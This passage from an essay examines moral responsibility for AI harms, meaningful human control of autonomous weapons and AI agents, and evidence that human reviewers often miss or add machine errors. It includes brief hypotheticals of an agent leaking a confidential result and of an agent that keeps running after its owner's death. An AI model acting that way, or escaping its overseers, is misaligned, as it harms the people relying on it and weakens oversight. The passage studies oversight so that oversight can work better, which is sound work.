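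Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technology, and blaming a culprit is only one of them. After a death, the careful hospital can investigate, correct the model and change how its doctors use it, all of which benefits future patients. But these steps don't tell the family who wronged them, so Tigard's reply leaves the retribution gap open, and also the culpability gap for anyone who thinks the death warrants blame.

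### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs asks what would be so bad about a responsibility gap if there were one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that a gap is not necessarily a problem. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault. Matthias himself gave the example of a Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm while being driven remotely with a twenty-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost.

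Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see two practical dangers in treating gaps so calmly. People who can escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. But the law can do much to reduce both dangers without finding anyone to blame. If the careful hospital must pay for every death that follows a missed diagnosis, it has a reason to reduce the three deaths to two, and the families receive some compensation either way.

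This answer assumes that victims can make someone compensate them. A civilian whose family died in a foreign air strike may have no court to go to, and the gap is then harmful. The answer also doesn't address Sparrow's moral claim that the relatives of dead soldiers have a right to know who was responsible and why, whatever effect this has on future wars. Königs disputes that claim too, but their disagreement is about what justice in war requires, which no liability scheme can settle.

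### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener suggests that people can fill the responsibility gap voluntarily. An official can make herself answerable for a harm by declaring, even afterwards, that she takes responsibility for it, just as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it. Doing so obliges her to face the victims, explain what happened and answer their questions, but does not make her guilty. The chair of the careful hospital's board could do this for the three families.

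She could also decline, and then the proposal gives the families nothing. Or the wrong person might step forward, such as a nurse whose managers have pressed her to do so. A later paper, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), defends a stronger view that does not depend on anyone volunteering. It argues that someone who sets the rules under which an AI agent acts owes an answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The paper calls this strict moral answerability. In one of its examples, the head of a research group has an agent that sorts her messages, sends routine replies and declines meetings. If it leaks a confidential result despite sensible instructions, she can't just tell her colleagues that the agent did it.

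In the case of the careful hospital, this gives the families a named person who must answer to them. That may be the best anyone can offer them, because the board did nothing to deserve punishment. It does not help when nobody is left to answer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers legal personhood for several cases, including a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died.

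Trystan Goetze grounds a similar duty in what he calls moral entanglement. A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window apologises and pays for the glass, although she did nothing wrong, because her life is bound up with the child's. Goetze argues that the designers of an autonomous system are similarly entangled with its conduct. Sparrow used parents to make the opposite point, but his example was children who had left their parents' care. A triage model that its supplier still monitors and retrains is more like a child living at home. The comparison is weaker for a programmer who wrote part of a shared code library ten years ago, or for a worker who labelled a few hundred scans, and it provides no way to divide the duty among thousands of slightly entangled people.

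### A claimed proof of impossibility

In April 2026 Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claimed to have proved mathematically that some groups of people and AI agents cannot have a legitimate system of accountability. The groups in question contain a loop of mutual influence. For example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. For every type of outcome, an accountability system must divide responsibility into shares among the individual members of the group, and it must satisfy four axioms:

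- **Attributability:** a member has a share only if her action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** no member's share is larger than the probability that she could have assigned to the outcome, given what she knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, one for how much it acts outside human approval and one for how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. They argue that some outcomes arise only from the interaction in the smallest loop that includes both a human and a machine. No member of that loop, they say, can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such loops.

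The rest is short. By attributability, only the n members of the loop can have shares in the outcome. By the foreseeability bound, none of these shares exceeds 1 − Λ, so together they cannot exceed n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when

n(1 − Λ) < 1, that is, when Λ > 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares can add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, an audit or an oversight board would not help unless it made the agents less autonomous.

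Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples mostly fall below the threshold. They introduce the problem with AI agents that reallocate a hospital's ventilators against the doctors' protocol, after which a patient dies. In their calculation for a simplified hospital, Λ is only 0.175. The calculation leaves out the agent that allocates resources, because its only loop is with another machine. A group of trading agents reaches 0.621, just under the threshold, and only a hypothetical, more autonomous version crosses it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 invented groups, but they acknowledge that these simulations test the model's consistency and not its fit to real systems.

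Someone who believes in blameless accidents would reject the completeness axiom, at least if responsibility means blame. There may be no fixed amount of blame for the three deaths at the careful hospital that somebody must bear. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom partly by pointing to joint and several liability, which makes each of several defendants liable to the victim for the whole of an indivisible loss. That makes it a poor model for shares that add up to 1.

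The foreseeability bound is even harder to accept. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger, killing her. He could foresee her death with probability one in six, so the axiom limits his responsibility to a sixth. If he alone caused her death, the completeness axiom assigns him all of it. The axioms therefore contradict each other even without an AI or a loop. Most people would hold him fully responsible, because he knowingly took a serious risk with no justification. For the same reason, Matthias was wrong to dismiss statistical knowledge.

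The claim that no one in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ is also doubtful. A trader who has seen a group of agents lose money on nine days out of ten can put the probability of a loss tomorrow at about 0.9, however autonomous the agents are. The proof's premise that her private information tells her little about the outcome does not imply its conclusion that she must think the outcome unlikely.

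Finally, the proof starts with the loop already running and counts only its members as causes of the critical outcome. The board that bought the agents and connected them would have a share of zero, even though the loop would not exist without its decision. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals, and they say the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Courts already do something similar when they treat a hospital as a single defendant.

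## What meaningful human control requires

Matthias and Sparrow thought that nobody could be responsible for some of a learned system's errors because nobody had enough control over it. One response is to use such a system only where someone has enough control to be responsible for what it does. Under this demand, known as meaningful human control, people must control a system's consequential acts in substance and not only in form. Many governments and scholars accept it for weapons but disagree about what it requires.

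### The origin of the phrase

In March 2013 a junior British defence minister assured parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine, however, described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, as only a small technical step. According to the doctrine, this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

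The campaign group Article 36 responded that April. Article 36 (2013), in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involved. Somebody sets some parameters for every weapon's mission, so the group argued that setting parameters could not be enough. It listed three requirements:

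- **Information:** the people who plan and carry out an attack know about the target area, why each object is a proposed target, the aim of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
- **Action:** a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several targets, but on this view control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and the likely effects. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

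Some weapons already in service, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles, fire without anyone approving each shot. According to the 2013 paper, the usual argument for their legality is that the operator understands what the sensor responds to and limits where or for how long the weapon operates. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on setting such limits, but did not itself settle how far control over place and time could replace approval of each shot.

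### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the main philosophical account. It started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it. Guidance control has two parts.

The first part is that the process leading to the action responds to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone collapse in the street and know he ought to help, yet stay indoors because of his phobia. The second part is that the process is the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of them. Someone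 who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it. A brainwashed person's decisions may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

Neither part of guidance control requires the person to be close to the outcome when it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn each part into a condition on the whole system of people and machines.

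### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if the facts were different. For example, if a commander would call off an attack because children were at the target, the system must detect children when they are there, avoid reporting them when they are not, and change its behaviour accordingly.

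A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The condition does not require perfection, and someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

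Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps to design or use the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Everyone means well, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one meets both requirements.

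### An approval button and a fenced area

Two imaginary systems for defending a port against attack drones show how the conditions work. In the first, software picks out aircraft to shoot down, and an operator must press a button to approve each shot. A new request arrives every twenty seconds. The operator has had no training, and the screen shows only a dot and the word "hostile".

The second system fires without human approval. A trained planner has confined it to one area of sea for one hour, after the authorities closed that area to ships and aircraft. She chose the closure because thorough testing showed that the system sometimes mistakes a light aircraft for a large drone.

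Suppose a family is flying a light aircraft near the port, which is a decisive reason to hold fire. If the first system's software mistakes the aircraft for a drone, the operator sees the same dot and the same word as before and presses the button. He can refuse, but nothing on the screen shows him which request to refuse. The second system might make the same mistake, but the family is unlikely to be inside the area, which the planner had closed to protect people like them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow for this kind of control, suggesting that separate lanes could keep an automated car under meaningful human control even if it cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists.

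The operator also fails the tracing condition. He may expect to be blamed for a mistake, but he doesn't know what mistakes the software makes. Someone else could meet the condition, such as the officer who installed the console, unless that officer relies on the operator to catch the errors. The planner knows the system's weaknesses and that she will have to answer for its use.

So the second system may be under more human control than the first, although nobody approves its shots. But this depends on how each system is used. With training, two minutes for each request and a view of the aircraft's route and radio signals, the first system's operator could recognise the family's aircraft wherever it flew. If the planner left her system running for a month, her knowledge of who was in the area would go out of date. Even within the hour, a rescue helicopter might enter after forty minutes, and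 the system could not respond to this new reason not to fire unless it recognised the helicopter or someone could stop it.

Under Article 36's standards, the operator takes the required positive step but lacks the required information. The planner has the information and takes a positive step when she switches the system on. But if ten drones arrive separately, it is debatable whether she has started one attack or ten. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell would require a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The scholar Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough.

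Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control well in advance, but they doubt that today's commanders know enough to do so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to judge before using such a weapon. The list includes whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether the general's staff could switch the weapon off immediately.

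An organisation trying to comply with a principle of human control can end up with only an approval button. Longo describes how principles become procedures, such as checklists and audit trails, which then become prompts on an operator's screen. Operators may remain formally responsible but lose the practical means to interrupt the system or question its output. The next section examines the evidence on how often real supervisors catch errors.

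### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to work from. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four properties from them that are more practical, using automated cars and hiring software as examples. The last column of the table applies these properties to the planner's system.

| Property | What it requires | What an engineer could check |
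|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | An explicit statement of where the system can work and where it ought to, with limits that keep it there | Does the system stop firing at the boundary and when the hour ends, even if its satellite positioning fails? |
| Compatible representations | People and machine have matching pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits | Can the planner predict what the system will do in recorded situations she has not seen? |
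| Ability and authority that match responsibility | People can actually influence the outcomes they must answer for | How long does an alarm leave her to stop a shot, and how long does she need? |
| Links between machine actions and human decisions | People know their responsibility when they decide, and investigators can find the decisions behind an outcome | Can an investigator identify who chose the boundary and what test results they had seen? |

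The first property extends an idea from the car industry, where an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also include what the system ought to do. Using a hammer as a weapon, for example, is possible but not acceptable. Engineers can enforce a geographical limit with software that keeps a vehicle inside a set area. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and they are difficult to measure. Designers therefore need to consult the people affected, and may conclude that nobody should use the system in some settings.

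The second property can fail even if both the person and the machine are working well. If a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software operates as if the driver is, nobody may be steering.

The third amounts to a rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but she is unable to use it if the car warns her only at the last second. A manager who signs off software's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has the same problem. The operator with the approval button has authority over 180 shots an hour but can judge almost none of them.

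The fourth is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. Someone must understand the system, and its makers and users must also record their decisions so that others can trace an outcome back to them. A log meets only part of this requirement, because it can show that a manager approved a setting without showing that she understood what might follow.

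### Objections

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined. The two conditions make it more precise, but applying them still requires judgements about which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough. "Reasonable care" in negligence law is similarly vague, but courts have clarified what it means over many cases. There is no comparable body of decisions on meaningful human control. The draft texts of the UN weapons talks use a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

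Another objection is that a system could satisfy the tracking condition with no person present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because their aim is to preserve responsibility, but anyone who agrees with Heyns that a human being must deliberate about each killing will not. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who wants to make an unlawful attack for strategic reasons and knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. On their account, the weapon is under her meaningful control, which is why she is plainly guilty. A treaty that required only meaningful human control would therefore not prohibit her attack, although existing law does.

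The account also leaves open whose reasons the system must track. A passenger who is late for a flight may want her car to speed, while people crossing the road want it to slow down. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should follow society's traffic rules rather than a driver's personal interpretation of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, from distal ones, such as a plan to get home safely. A car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still fail to respond to distal ones. The distinction does not settle whose reasons should prevail when people disagree.

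Herman Veluwenkamp raised a further difficulty, which Baum and colleagues discuss. He argued that a system should track the reasons that count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. But some of these reasons apply to everybody. A child in the road gives the driver, the manufacturer and any passer-by the same reason to stop the car. A car that stops for the child tracks this shared reason, so the tracking condition cannot identify which of them is responsible for the car, and the tracing condition would have to do so alone.

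Control and responsibility can also occur without each other. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, redefine the control gap as a discrepancy between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or emulate. An officer who knowingly deploys an untested weapon is responsible for the harm precisely because they lack proper control over it. Finding someone to blame therefore does not show that a system was under control. Conversely, the careful hospital had good control over its triage model, yet perhaps nobody was to blame for the three deaths. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. This distinction seems right, because an investigation can identify who is responsible without making the system any safer.

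### Anticipatory oversight of AI agents

The planner exercises control before her system fires. Baum and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI agents, called anticipatory oversight. They draw on Thomas Sheridan's division of a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. A supervisor can do little useful monitoring of an agent that takes dozens of actions an hour, so more of the supervisor's work has to happen before and after the agent acts.

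Someone who approved each action would also miss some harms that appear only across many actions. The research leader whose agent declines meetings might find every refusal sensible, because the slot was taken or the request came late. Over a week, however, most of the refusals might go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she regards supervising students as one of her main duties.

Before the agent starts work, she therefore writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

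- **Purposes:** what the agent should pursue, and which aims come first when they conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** what it may and may not do, such as sending unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- **Considerations:** the values and duties it should weigh when no specific rule settles the case, such as her duty to her students.
- **Escalation triggers:** when it must stop and ask her, for example when it is unsure who a correspondent is.

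The agent works under this agenda, and she revises the agenda after inspecting the pattern of the agent's actions. The inspection may show her a commitment she had never thought to write down. Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp. The duty to supervise these students is hers because she is their supervisor, so an agent that tracks this duty is tracking her reasons and not just reasons that everyone shares. This answer works only when a system acts for someone with an identifiable role.

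The scheme also helps show who must answer for a failure. She is at fault if the agenda was inadequate or she never read the records. The provider must answer if the software could not represent the agenda or the agent did not follow it. On Baum and colleagues' view, both may have to answer fully for the same harm. They reject the assumption in Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided into shares.

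Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda and a regular inspection schedule can create an illusion of control if nobody really uses them. Their framework makes this easier to detect but does not prevent it. They hold that people should postpone using an agent for high-risk work if its records are unreadable or its instructions cannot be revised reliably. Their analysis covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it applies to institutions such as hospitals or to agents that negotiate with one another.

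The planner's job is easier than the research leader's, because coordinates can define a patch of sea but not a duty to students. But the research leader can safely learn from mistakes, since she can rebook a student's meeting the following week. When the first mistake might kill someone, inspection afterwards can't prevent that death, so it matters much more to test the agenda in simulation before the agent acts.

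## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

The operator with the approval button was there to catch the software's mistakes. A reviewer in his position can fail in two ways, by letting a wrong output through or by changing a right one. Let e be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then

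e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term is for the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is for the errors the reviewer adds. Review therefore helps only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a triage model handles 10,000 patients and is wrong about 1% of them. A doctor who corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs removes 50 errors and adds 99, raising the error rate from 1% to 1.49%. With a worse model that is wrong 10% of the time, the same doctor removes 500 errors and adds 90, and the rate falls to 5.9%. Her review leaves the error rate unchanged when the model is wrong about 2% of the time. To improve on the better model while still catching half of its errors, she would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 of its correct outputs.

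This model weights all errors equally. If her review stops 50 dying patients from being sent home but keeps 99 healthy people in overnight, it is well worth doing. The model also leaves out the delay that review causes and anything the supplier learns from her corrections. Most importantly, it holds d and f fixed, although both depend on her workload, what she can see and how often the machine is wrong.

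### What the experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

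The losses came from tasks at which the AI was stronger than people, where adding a person lowered performance below the AI's own (g = −0.54). Where people were stronger, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the triage doctor does. Two of the tasks used the same experimental design and an AI with the same accuracy.

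| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so the difference in final accuracy comes entirely from how many of its errors people corrected and how many of its correct answers they spoiled. The people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% accuracy. Those judging hotel reviews must have spoiled at least one in twenty of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If so, that is a problem for supervision, since organisations often buy a machine because it outperforms the staff who will check it.

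Most of those systems predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that is limited to generative AI and covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though the second result is based on only 171 comparisons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

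In the update's experiments, people worked with a generative system on a task, which differs from watching an agent take hundreds of actions. Anthropic's claim that its automated check of agents outperformed manual review fits the pattern, but Anthropic sells the product.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Experimenters can give people false advice on purpose to measure how often they accept a particular wrong answer, which pooled averages don't show. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used this method to study automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite other evidence. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a randomly right or wrong recommendation,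 said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

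Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, measured how often people switched their answers to follow wrong AI advice. In May 2025 they repeated an earlier experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

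Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because the number of rounds doesn't seem to fit their description of the analysis. They say it was limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it contains 1,592 rounds from the public, about as many as the design would yield for all easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560). If the analysis did include all of those rounds, participants who were right at the start and heard the AI agree would be counted as rejecting its advice.

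### Why supervisors miss errors

A doctor who approves forty discharges a shift from a model that is wrong 1% of the time will meet an error every two or three shifts. After long runs of correct outputs, she comes to see checking as wasted effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors from failing to check when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So d, the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor catches, tends to fall as the machine improves. If the doctor's d dropped from 50% to 20% with the better model, the error rate after her review would be 1.79%.

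Time pressure may make people defer to the AI more. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often, but those rounds gave them both less time and a more obscured picture, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Too many redundant warnings can also make hospital staff respond less to critical ones, which Ahmed and colleagues describe as alert fatigue.

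A reviewer cannot detect some of the machine's errors because she relies on the same information. If a nurse records "pulled a muscle" and leaves out the sudden onset of the pain, the omission will mislead both the model and the doctor reading the notes. Suppose that half of a model's errors come from bad records, and that the doctor catches none of those but 80% of the rest. Her d, the share of all errors she catches, is then only 40%. Studying the same records more carefully will not raise it much, so she has to examine the patient.

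Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared only procedures done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

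That is a relative fall of about a fifth, and it appeared quickly. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and differences in patients or season could explain part of the fall. The effect may also differ for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reported that those who trained with detection software later did better in their independent work. A beginner may learn what a growth looks like from software that points to it, while an expert may search less hard. Neither study measured how well doctors correct the software's mistakes, but a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will probably also notice fewer that the software has missed.

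### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All of these causes were present when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, Patriots brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, three airmen died in all, and another American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had wrongly tracked it. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two allied aircraft out of eleven targets, the other nine being Iraqi missiles. Patriot did not use machine learning, so the case is evidence about human supervision but not about errors that come from training data.

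In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its report on Patriot. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that the 40 American batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained the operators to trust the system. SpaceNews reported that the board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

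The crews had little time, since one type of Iraqi missile had a flight time of six to seven minutes and another three to four, according to lecture slides by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The slides also say that a missed missile might kill thousands of people, and a mistaken shot at an aircraft fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot 10, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1%. If the average missile would kill only 10, the threshold is 50%. A crew who imagined the worst case would therefore have had a reason to accept almost any warning the system gave.

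The machine and the crew also lacked the same information. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe device, which answers an electronic challenge from their own side. The Register (2004) described a British defence minister's report that linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of this device. The report added that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. The Defense Science Board also found that the military had been unable to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other battlefield sensors.

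Finally, the operators were out of practice. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that for twelve years it had trained Patriot officers mainly to fight ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

After the second shootdown, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Operators then had a chance to refuse to fire, but they still needed working identification equipment to tell which target was a friendly aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reported that the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it.

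More human control would not have prevented every such tragedy. Kahn and colleagues write that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian before the ship shot it down, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. In the formula, the Vincennes crew's mistake belongs under f, while a Patriot crew that accepts a false target lowers d.

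### Which remedies work

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the West Point results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, and the army had selected them long before the experiment. The two surveys were also three years apart. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Training may help most when it makes people better at the task itself, which would fit the finding that people improve on a machine's results when they can outperform it.

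Designers often try to help supervisors by showing how confident the machine is or why it reached its answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither feature made a significant difference. The 2026 update linked explanations with larger gains over people working alone, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory and warn against reading it as cause and effect. Explanations can also make people trust wrong answers more. The effect of information about reliability seems to depend on who receives it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training", while the label made almost no difference to the comparison group. In the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding it brought no benefit, and it would help only where the label was accurate.

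Another idea is to make the supervisor record a judgement before she sees the machine's. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, yet wrong advice still changed nearly a fifth of the public's answers in the easier rounds. Recording a judgement first may reduce the problem without eliminating it, but neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell by how much. It also takes time, and a triage doctor who must examine each patient before seeing the model's score will save little work by using the model.

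The most promising remedy may be to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Suppose the triage model that makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases marks 1,000 cases as uncertain, including 60 of its errors. If the doctor reviews only those 1,000, with the same d of 50% and f of 1%, she corrects 30 errors and adds about 9. That leaves 79 errors, compared with 149 if she reviews everything and 100 if she reviews nothing.

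There is little direct evidence for dividing work this way. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and machines in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the range of uncertainty ran from a clear loss to a large gain. In the 2026 update, division of labour was again associated with better results. The method misses errors that the model doesn't mark as uncertain, so nobody would look at the other 40 mistakes in the example. The man with the torn aorta had a low risk score, and the model might well not have marked his case as uncertain. A hospital would also need to inspect a random sample of the unmarked cases.

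A hospital needs to know its own d and f to choose sensibly among these remedies. It could measure them by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the doctors' work and giving some of those cases a deliberately wrong score. This would also make wrong scores more common, which might keep the doctors more alert.

### Rules that assume supervision works

Without such measurements, many governments have required human review when algorithms are used. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and related documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule that an agency can satisfy by having a person approve the machine's decisions without examining them. Others require that an official be free to override the algorithm. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful"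 oversight, in which the official can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the other relevant information.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these rules require. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. So letting people override an algorithm can raise f as well as d.

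His second argument is that these rules do harm even when everyone follows them, because the presence of a reviewer reassures the public and makes a poor algorithm acceptable. In terms of the formula, an agency tolerates a higher e because it counts on a d it has never measured. Green's example is *State v Loomis*, the COMPAS case, in which the court relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard and reasoned that this judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it only confirms what judges would have done anyway. To improve sentences, it has to influence them, and then the court needs a reason to think judges can tell a good score from a bad one.

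Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to submit the justification for public review and approval. He thinks an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned. He was writing while the European Union was still drafting its AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

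Supervision can work. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the people classifying birds did better still. This is a reason to adopt his proposal, because supervision that works in one office may fail in another, and only a test can show the difference. A bigger difficulty is that the body responsible for approving the algorithm could also end up approving it without proper scrutiny, especially if it has to rely on figures from the agency or the supplier.

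### The moral crumple zone

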